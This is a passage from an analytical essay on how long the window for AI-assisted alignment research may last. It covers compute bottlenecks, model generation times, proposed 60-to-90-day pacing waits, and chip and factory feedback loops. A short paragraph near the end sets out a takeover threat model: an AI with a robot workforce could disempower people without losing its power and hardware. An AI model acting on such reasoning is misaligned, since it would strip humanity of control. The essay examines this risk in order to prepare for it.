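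Chan and colleagues also have the intuition that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. That is likely true, but it is weak evidence about how much extra labour would help. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a tenth of the labour would cut research input by more than 80%, while ten times the labour would raise it by only about 80%. When inputs are strong complements, a shortage of either one holds back research. It would also not be a coincidence if today's companies were near the point where extra labour stops helping, since they choose how to divide their budgets between staff and chips and have no reason to buy far too much of either.

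Forethought also argues that values of $\sigma$ between 0.83 and 1 make little difference until labour has grown around 100,000-fold. This is fair for the question of whether software explodes, but the difference affects the length of the window much earlier. With 900 times the labour, a $\sigma$ of 0.83 gives ten times the research input, compared with 30 times for a $\sigma$ of 1, and the window lasts 18 months instead of nine.

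### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Companies could also get more out of the chips they have, most obviously by running smaller experiments. If a company needs to test at a tenth of the frontier scale today, and AI researchers learn to draw the same conclusion from a test at a hundredth, it can run ten times as many tests. Even at $\sigma = 0$, software would then improve about four times as fast, and the 72 months in the bottom row of the first table would shrink to 18. A fixed gain of this kind greatly shortens the time AI takes to cross a gap of limited size, although Whitfill and Wu note that it doesn't affect whether growth is eventually explosive.

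Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the methods. But the most valuable discoveries may be the hardest to make this way. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) examines whether rapid algorithmic advances could drive the takeoff in AI 2027. According to Josephson's summary of the work, a University of Chicago team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate.

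Other measurements support this. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms that it lacks the hardware to use. A more hopeful explanation is that companies have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to keep growing. Researchers who knew that their chips would stay fixed might look for and find different algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

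A company can also waste fewer experiments. Forethought expects abundant AI labour to choose better ideas to test, design tests more carefully, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. AI can also check code for bugs before an expensive run. The share of experimental compute that is wasted today limits these gains. If, for example, nine-tenths goes to runs that fail through errors or teach nobody anything, perfect planning would yield ten times as many useful experiments, but only twice as many if the wasted share is half. I know of no published figure for that share, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

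Early evidence on AI's skill at this is mixed. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% gain takes human contributors about $2,500 of labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Running more agents of that quality would mostly have used up chip time.

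Efficiency gains could do more than any of this, because they recur. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Each software improvement raises both the number of experiments and the amount of labour, so neither input stays fixed. Forethought thinks this removes the basis of the compute objection.

How far the need for experiments stretches the window depends on how much each efficiency gain increases the number of useful experiments. The estimates here assume the worst case, $\sigma = 0$, where only experiments limit progress, with a fixed stock of chips and Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other parameters. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments, AI crosses three year-equivalents in about 14 months. If it raises the number by only 41%, the crossing takes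 about 50 months. If it adds none, the crossing takes more than 80 years. The 14-month figure is too optimistic, because the last doublings in that run would take only hours.

In Whitfill and Wu's second version, efficiency gains don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms improve the small test and the frontier training run equally. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress should then have slowed, but it hasn't. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. The lack of a slowdown is decent evidence against a $\sigma$ of exactly 0. It is weaker evidence about the leading companies, which have raised their spending on chips enormously and may have kept up their number of large experiments. They also hired many more researchers over the same period,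 which could have hidden the effect of a growing shortage of experiments.

Some improvements need few or no large experiments. In the 2023 talk, Davidson pointed out that fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, and that better prompting or software tools around a model often need no retraining. Such changes can improve performance in one area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes as much as a twentyfold increase. Davidson considered the need for experiments the strongest objection to a tenfold speed-up of software progress, but not a decisive one, because millions of AI workers would need to find only one way around it.

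As in Amdahl's law, the parts of a system that AI cannot improve eventually limit the whole. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could come in a spurt, as AI uses up the improvements that take few resources to test, and slow down again when only those that take many remain. The spurt could still carry AI across part of the window very quickly.

Forethought estimated an overall 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, which is five year-equivalents at the recent rate of tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden later estimated a 57% chance of three year-equivalents in a year, but they assumed $\sigma = 1$, which Forethought had already said was probably a little too high.

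### What AI researchers expect to run short

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some of the researchers who discussed computing power saw the shortage as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

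In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, since AI can already produce many ideas. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few. If judgement is the last research skill AI acquires, a company could have an enormous supply of labour for writing and running experiments well before AI can help it choose which ones should get the chips.

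The interviews are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how tight the limits are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, the sample was not random, and one author sorted the answers into themes. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the current systems, but they also have commercial reasons for optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies.

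Limited computing power also came up in ten interviews as a reason for companies to keep their best models to themselves, since chips that serve customers cannot do research. A company short of experiments could move chips from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue that pays for new chips. At $\sigma = 0$, doubling the chips for experiments in this way would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast.

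### Testing for acceleration without knowing σ

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates of $\sigma$ inconclusive. They propose to measure the strength of the feedback loop more directly. Progress accelerates without any growth in chips or human labour if

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per unit of capability} \times \text{capability gain per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

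Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The first term comes from comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third term, estimated from the link between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, is about 6.5. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

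Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic staff reported becoming about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

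Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach 15% per point. Anthropic staff reported a gain of about that size in the October 2026 polls, but for a newer model that presumably scores higher, so the gain per point would be smaller. More importantly, with the number of chips fixed, a twelvefold rise in researchers' productivity increases research input by a factor of only about 3.5, even at $\sigma = 1$ with equal weights.

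The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year. Using the tenfold estimate, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already pass the test. The calculation also uses growth in research inputs from before companies gave AI agents large amounts of computing power. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the fast part of the window has yet to begin.

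In this framework, a low $\sigma$ would make the gain per point fall as labour became abundant and experiments scarce, because each further improvement in AI would add less to research. The gain per point could rise past the threshold, start an acceleration, and then fall back below the threshold before AI had crossed the whole gap. Companies could watch for this by tracking how long finished ideas wait for chips, or how much more their teams discover when given more chips.

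Like Ho and Whitfill, Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like randomised experiments, but with labour varied as well as computing power. Because such experiments are expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey is cheap, but doubling is too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research input by 41% if $\sigma$ is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases far better, since the gains would be 216% and 82%, but managers have less experience to base an answer on.

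## Training time and the interval between model generations

A discovery about how to train models speeds up the next round of research only once it is part of a working model, even if the company has plenty of chips for experiments. The company has to design, train and test that model, then put it to work. The time this takes is the generation time, a term Ord borrows from the study of population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

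Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), by Davidson, estimated that a frontier training run takes about three months and that frontier models come one to two years apart. The gap has since narrowed. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. But release dates are a poor guide to generation time, the time from a model's first design to its use. A company that designs one model while training another could release a model every three months even if each takes six months to produce. The feedback loop in which models help design their successors would then take six months, because a model can't help design a successor whose design is already finished. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for reinforcement learning and for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model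 learns from a huge amount of data.

### The window as a number of generations

The alignment research window lasts for the sum of the generation times between the two thresholds. Six generations of three months each last 18 months. If the thresholds are three year-equivalents apart, as in the earlier examples, each model is half a year-equivalent better than the last. Progress is then twice the old pace, which is about what METR estimated for Anthropic.

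The next table keeps the three-month generations but makes the jumps larger. It starts with a model exactly at the opening threshold.

| Progress per generation | Generations | Window | Models between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 year-equivalents | 6 | 18 months | 5 |
| 1 year-equivalent | 3 | 9 months | 2 |
| 1.5 year-equivalents | 2 | 6 months | 1 |
| 3 year-equivalents | 1 | 3 months | None |

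If a six-month window consisted of six one-month generations instead of two three-month ones, researchers would have five intermediate models to study for a month each, rather than one for three months. They need several models to learn how a failure such as deception changes as models improve, but a slow investigation of a single model needs the longer interval.

Ord warns that larger jumps per release would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI. At the extreme, a single jump can cross the whole window. Suppose the model a company finishes in January is half a year-equivalent short of the opening threshold, so it gives alignment researchers only modest help. The company then combines several discoveries in one training run, and the model it finishes in April is four year-equivalents better, which puts it half a year-equivalent past the closing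 threshold. Dividing the distance between the thresholds by the average speed would give a window of a little over two months, but no finished model fell between the thresholds.

That jump would be far larger than recent surprises such as Claude Mythos Preview, which was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. A company can also save and test copies of a model partway through training, since the model improves gradually. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Unfinished copies would give researchers some of the missing intermediate systems, but the researchers would have time to study them only if the company held back the finished model.

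### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

The equations of the software feedback loop treat improvement as continuous, so every gain in software immediately adds to research labour. With strong enough returns, capability then reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each cycle of the loop takes a fixed time. If each generation takes three months, a company completes only four a year, and each adds a finite amount. If capability starts at 2 and every generation squares it, it reaches 65,536 after a year. Capability grows extremely fast in this example, but it is still finite on every later date.

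Infinite growth in finite time therefore requires infinitely many generations in finite time. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th generation, the sum

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

has to be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Generations of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, each half as long as the last, satisfy it because they add up to 24 months however many there are. Generations of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, where the $n$th takes $12/n$ months, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first hundred take more than five years, and the total grows without limit.

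The size of each improvement matters little. Adding the same amount of capability each generation is enough to reach infinity in finite time if the generation times satisfy the condition, but no finite improvement per generation is enough if they don't.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If each generation improves capability by the same percentage, then once generation time stops falling, growth becomes the fast exponential described earlier and the window has no maximum length.

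None of this guarantees a long window, because a few large jumps could reach the closing threshold. But a minimum generation time makes the most extreme forecasts hard to believe. In the fastest run of the software loop shown earlier, with $r$ at 2.4, the 24th doubling of software took 17 hours. To keep that pace with three-month generations, each generation would have to contain about 127 doublings, which is almost enough to reach the highest software ceiling that Davidson and Houlden considered.

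### How much retraining slows the loop

Forethought tested the effect of retraining in a variant of the Davidson–Houlden model. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. The variant assumes that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, the company uses one doubling of efficiency to halve its training time. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it doubles after every six in this variant.

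In the main model, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by $2^x$, where $x = \beta - \lambda\alpha$. The variant replaces $x$ with

$$\frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

With the median values, $x$ changes from −0.05 to about −0.048. AI then takes 6.3 months instead of 6.2 to cross three year-equivalents, a delay of three days. When $r$ is 2.4, retraining adds about 12 days to a three-month window.

Retraining barely changed the overall forecast either. The chance of three years' progress within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years' progress was 19% with retraining and 17% without. The slight increases are probably mostly random variation between sets of runs. Retraining also makes slowdowns milder in this variant, because a company whose progress is slowing can let its training runs grow longer again.

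The effect is small because the variant assumes that training runs keep getting shorter as progress speeds up. Under that assumption, a three-month run would have to shrink to 11 days once full automation had made software progress eight times as fast. In the median case, it would last about five days by the 24th doubling.

Retraining matters much more if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take months. In the March 2025 note, Forethought modelled a company whose first fully automated researchers took 100 days to train. The company split its training compute equally between finding better algorithms and continually retraining the model. Under one set of assumptions, the modelled software level went to infinity in five months without retraining and 16 months with it. With an initial training run of 30 days, the 16 months fell to 10. Davidson concluded that the explosion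 would probably not finish within ten months unless training runs became shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining were large.

A similar calculation uses the median values of the Davidson–Houlden model and lets research labour improve only when a new AI model goes into use. In the table below, each new model contains every software improvement found so far, and the old model does the research until the new one is ready.

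| Generation time | Models needed to cross three year-equivalents | Window |
|---|---|---|
| None (instant updates) | – | 6 months |
| 1 month | 9 | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 12 months |
| 5 months | 3 | 15 months |

A three-month interval between model generations doubles the alignment research window compared with instant updates. But lengthening the interval from one month to three adds only three months to the window, because the old model keeps finding improvements and each new model improves more on the last. These figures probably overstate the delay, because Forethought's eightfold initial speed-up already partly accounts for training time and the calculation ignores all improvements that work without a new model.

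### What could shorten a generation

Improvements that need no long training run, such as better prompts, avoid most of this delay. Ord estimates that one round of AI-driven improvement takes seconds when AI redesigns its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A round takes months for better pre-training, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. He expects the fastest rounds to stop producing gains soon if the model itself stays the same, but they could still make the early part of the research window shorter than the training schedule suggests.

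Companies can shorten training runs by using efficiency gains to train faster, but there may be a limit. Training adjusts a model in a long sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips can speed up each step, up to a point, but the steps must still run in order. Davidson assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips, and warns that retraining could otherwise slow the loop much more.

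Preparing data could also take longer. Companies now train models on good text from the internet, examples from paid experts, and tasks such as reproducing software that people have built. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that these methods draw on human work, which contains no examples of superhuman performance, so AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow the software loop but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

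Testing is the step that companies can shorten most easily. A test that gives a model a week of work takes a week, and an impatient company can skip it. But skipping it would deprive researchers of what they most need from the window, a chance to find out what each model does before it helps to build the next.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would add

A law could also set a minimum generation time, for example by requiring the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. Over six generations, the waits would add 360 to 540 days, extending an 18-month window to between 30 and 36 months.

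Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does the same calculation for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. Six generations would give 84 days of waiting, which he considers wholly inadequate, and he adds that six may be a gross overestimate. He notes that the calculation assumes no progress during the waits.

That assumption makes the simple sum far too high, because the previous model continues the research. In the last table, lengthening each generation from three months to five adds three months to the window, whereas four separate two-month waits would add eight. Gould and Bostock likewise found that a 60-day wait produces a delay of 126 days, only about a third of the 360-day sum. They note that Amodei earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The simple sum would provide that much time, but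 their modelled delay is much shorter.

Part of the delay may also come too early to lengthen the window. Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which would add only about 1.5 to 3 months between those milestones. The estimate assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving in small steps if regulators compared each model only with its predecessor.

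The wait would matter more if the loop became very fast. A 60-day wait would extend a three-month generation to about five months, and a one-week generation to almost ten weeks. With this wait, no company could complete more than about six generations a year, so the Zeno condition could never hold.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and a co-author discuss a related rule, the deployment lag. Under a six-month lag, a company could use a model for AI research only if it was at least six months old or no more capable than a model that was. They rate the lag about as highly as, or slightly below, a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. They favour combining the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag helps more in the long run.

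Postponing a single training run gains much less time. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland's model suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Research continues in the meantime, and the later run benefits from it. Anthropic also used the postponement to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

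Repeated waits could help alignment research even where they barely delay AI progress. Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's 14-day rule both restrict only the use of a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Alignment researchers could use the new model from the first day, while capabilities researchers still had to work with its predecessor. Over six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would give alignment researchers a total of 12 to 18 months with the better model. To keep that advantage, a company would have to separate alignment work from capabilities work, which is difficult because the two share so much engineering.

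## Chips, factories and energy as a slower feedback loop

If AI software cannot keep accelerating by itself, AI progress has to wait for more and better chips. The alignment research window could then last years instead of months. AI can speed up chipmaking too, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### The three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish the software loop from two slower ones. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines TSMC uses). Better chips run more and better AI, which designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips run AI that designs better robots.

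| Loop | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About $10^{12}$ |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, and many more to print enough chips | About $10^6$ |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About $10^5$ |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each exponent is also the number of years of progress that loop could supply at that pace. The software figure is very uncertain. Chips could improve only about a hundredfold within the current paradigm of chipmaking. The full factor of a million assumes that they approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for an ordinary step of computation. The figure for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth, and collecting the sun's entire output would add another factor of a billion.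 None of these limits matters much for a window a few year-equivalents wide, since even a hundredfold improvement in chips is worth two year-equivalents.

The delays matter far more. Suppose AI designs a chip twice as good as today's. Manufacturers can start making it within weeks, but the chips already in data centres stay as they are. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that making as many AI chips as already exist takes about 12 months. After that year, the world has three times the computing power it started with, compared with twice under the old design, so doubling chip quality has yielded a 50% gain. A software improvement of the same size would reach every chip with the next model. One company could move faster by taking a larger share of the new chips for its own training runs, leaving fewer for everyone else.

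AI will probably automate the loops with the shortest delays first. AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. Chip researchers work outside these companies, often learn their skills through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than most of AI.

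### How many loops acceleration needs

A loop keeps accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Chips appear to have met this condition in the past. Each doubling of research on computing hardware has led to roughly five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, compared with Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 for software. But the research inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, and AI would at first multiply only the thinking. Chips will also get harder to improve as they approach physical limits.

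In factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so returns start at 1, and any improvement in robot design raises them. Scarce raw materials could reduce returns below 1, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that the software feedback loop alone would make progress accelerate, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. Adding a loop cannot weaken the others, so these estimates imply a 25% chance that software alone would fall short but adding chip technology would be enough, and a 15% chance that the third loop would also be needed.

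| What it takes for progress to accelerate | Implied chance |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Software and better chips | 25% |
| Software, better chips and more factories | 15% |
| Progress does not accelerate | 10% |

Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The numbers also don't convert directly into months, because software returns slightly below 1 can still carry AI through three year-equivalents of progress in about a year. The window would last several years only if the software loop were much weaker than that, or if full automation produced a much smaller initial jump, probably because experiments limited it.

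### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson modelled software, chips and spending together two years before dividing AI progress into feedback loops. In that compute-centric model, takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks and ends when it can do all of them.

The model started from a guess at the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all of the tasks. Davidson's best guess was that AI that can do 20% of them needs 10,000 times less. In the simulation, spending then grew and chips and algorithms improved, with AI doing a rising share of both chip and software research, until developers had enough effective compute for the full training run.

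The size of the gap was mostly a matter of judgement. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a model three times larger, trained on proportionately more data, needs about ten times the computing power. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human tasks, the gap might be as small as tenfold. But AI has great advantages over people at some tasks, such as those where memory helps or training data is plentiful, so it might do the easiest 20% long before the rest. Machines similarly took over most of the work people did in 1700 without coming close to general intelligence.

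At the recent pace of tenfold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years. Davidson's median time is three years, which requires an average pace only a third faster. The table gives Davidson's probabilities, including those mentioned earlier for a lower training requirement.

| What takeoff measures | Training requirement, with 2020 algorithms | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
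|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | $10^{36}$ operations | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | $10^{36}$ operations | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | $10^{31}$ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

A lower requirement shortens takeoff because developers reach the 20% mark while they can still enlarge their training runs quickly by buying a bigger share of the world's chips. If the requirement is high, they have already used up that option by then, and AI is also more likely to master the easy tasks long before the hard ones. Davidson found it difficult to get a takeoff of more than ten years without a requirement of at least $10^{38}$ operations.

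In the model's central run, progress is steepest around 2040, which now looks much too late. If AI is arriving earlier than that run projected, the training requirement is probably lower than $10^{36}$, and the bottom row is the better guide.

None of the rows measures the alignment research window. Davidson guessed that when takeoff began, AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8, which is below the opening threshold. By the middle definition, takeoff has arguably begun at Anthropic, where Claude already leads about a quarter of the research and development.

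Davidson's later software model, developed with Houlden, starts at full automation of AI research instead of tracking the whole economy. It uses the guess about training requirements only to estimate how far software can improve. It also assumes that labour can replace computing power more easily. The 2023 model set the ease of substitution at a level equivalent to a $\sigma$ of about 0.67, and the 2025 model set $\sigma$ to 1. Some of the shift towards faster takeoffs therefore comes from this assumption.

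Even with very aggressive settings, the 2023 model produced takeoffs lasting months, and this conclusion has held up. Davidson and colleagues cite it as one reason why Bostrom's old scenario of a takeoff in minutes, hours or days is very unlikely.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the estimate in October, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power has grown somewhat faster than recent sales, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold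 a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

This growth comes from both more chips and more powerful ones. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. Their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the average chip must have been about 20% more powerful.

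Growth in raw computing power also understates how much new chips add to AI labour. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better chips alone can therefore increase the supply of AI labour faster than the computing power available for training and testing models.

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, partly because the company took a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power. If they started at 20% and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world total grew 2.5-fold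 a year, they would hold 80% after about three years.

After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow dramatically faster. Spending is already straining company finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

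Electricity could be a tighter limit. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, describes an International Energy Agency report that found power supply barely keeping up with AI data centres. At 2.5-fold a year, computing capacity would grow 39-fold in four years. If power only doubled in that time, each watt would have to do about 20 times as much computing, so efficiency would have to double every year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, so its efficiency rose by only about a third a year. At that rate, with power doubling over four years, computing capacity would grow just 1.6-fold a year. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from one company, but computing capacity cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year while power only doubles in four years unless efficiency improves much faster.

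### Why more chips speed up research twice over

New chips speed up AI progress directly by letting developers train larger models and run more copies of them. They also allow more experiments, and a shortage of experiments may hold back the software loop. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats the total number of chips as a key factor in research, training and deployment.

The second effect is easiest to see in the worst case from the section on experiments, where only computing power limits research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the gain from extra experiments then balances the growing difficulty of finding ideas when

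$$\lambda\, g_C = \beta\, g_S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the number of times computing power doubles each year and $g_S$ is the same figure for software. With the median values of 0.6 for $\lambda$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, each doubling of chips supports 2.4 doublings of software. Fourfold growth in chips is two doublings a year, so it supports 4.8 doublings of software a year, slightly more than the four that companies achieved before AI sped up their research.

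The next table adds the direct effect, counting fourfold growth in chips as half a year-equivalent per year. Software starts at its old pace in every row and moves towards the pace in the second column.

| Growth in chips each year | Software doublings supported each year | Time for three year-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | More than 80 years |
| 1.6-fold | 1.6 | 6.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3.2 | Just under 4 years |
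| 4-fold | 4.8 | Just under 3 years |
| 10-fold | 8 | Just under 2 years |

If experiments are this scarce, hardware growth determines how long the window lasts. A leading company that has run out of other companies' chips to buy would slow from the growth rate in the fourth row to the rate in the third, which adds about a year to the window. A shortage of electricity could add two or three more. Hardware growth hardly matters if the software loop is strong. At 2.5-fold a year, a company gains less than 60% more computing power in six months, and AI might already have crossed the whole window by then.

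### The view that the factories have to come first

In the slow-takeoff view that Cotra sketches, progress accelerates strongly only once AI and robots have automated the whole chain that produces AI, from mines and power stations to chips and models. Until then, even AI that could do all of a scientist's thinking would speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, because people would still have to build the machines that replace human hands. The full transition would take years, and people outside AI companies would see new factories and robots well before it ended.

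The slow view rests on two claims: that a lack of experiments limits what thinking alone can achieve, and that robotics will lag behind AI's cognitive abilities. Both are plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade, with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. However, the slow view leaves out the middle case, in which AI improves the chips while people still build the factories. A better chip design requires no new factory or robots. Davidson and colleagues estimate only about a 15% chance that acceleration needs the full physical loop, and another 10% chance of no acceleration at all.

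A slow takeoff would give alignment researchers more time and governments more places to intervene. A software explosion could take place inside one company, most likely in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Acceleration that depends on chips also needs Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Davidson and colleagues expect countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to play a larger part if acceleration also depends on factories and energy. Any of these countries could slow the process, but more of them would have to agree to a speed limit.

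Robots may also lower the level of AI intelligence at which the research window closes. As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, an AI that disempowered them would risk losing its electricity and hardware. An AI with a robot workforce would not have that problem, so a level of intelligence too low for a takeover in today's economy could be enough in an automated one. This could offset some of the extra time from a slow takeoff.

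### How a slow start can lead to a fast finish

The time it takes to build factories determines how fast the physical loop runs at first, but AI can shorten that time as it improves. Suppose the first doubling of an automated industrial base takes two years, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The first four doublings take almost six years. The next 13 take less than four years, and the last of them takes about three weeks. By then industry has grown about 100,000-fold, close to the limit that Davidson and colleagues estimate for energy captured on Earth. The numbers are invented, but any loop with returns above 1 and a distant limit follows this pattern.

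It is hard to say how fast growth could become, but Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as today. Their evidence for chip production is that fruit flies, and therefore fruit fly brains, can double in number in days. Fly brains cannot run arbitrary software, so the comparison shows only that very fast physical copying is possible. If AI reaches the threshold that closes the alignment window while growth is still slow, the window is long and closes before the explosion. If the window both opens and closes during fast growth, researchers have only weaker AI to help them prepare during the slow years.

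Davidson and colleagues find three paths fairly plausible, including a gradual one and a rapid one. On the gradual path, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate growth, so it starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up later through the physical loop. On the rapid path, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens chipmaking delays so much that the slower loops start fast.

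The bumpy path lies between these two. A burst of software progress fades after a roughly thousandfold improvement, and progress then continues slowly through chips and factories until they too accelerate. A thousandfold improvement is three year-equivalents, the distance between the thresholds in the earlier examples, so the burst could cross the whole window before the lull begins. If the thresholds were five year-equivalents apart, the burst would cover the first three in about seven months at the median pace of the Davidson–Houlden model, and the last two would take two years at the old pace. The window would last about 31 months, and for most of that time researchers would have the help of AI systems far better than those available at its start.

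## Whether AI speeds up capabilities research before alignment research

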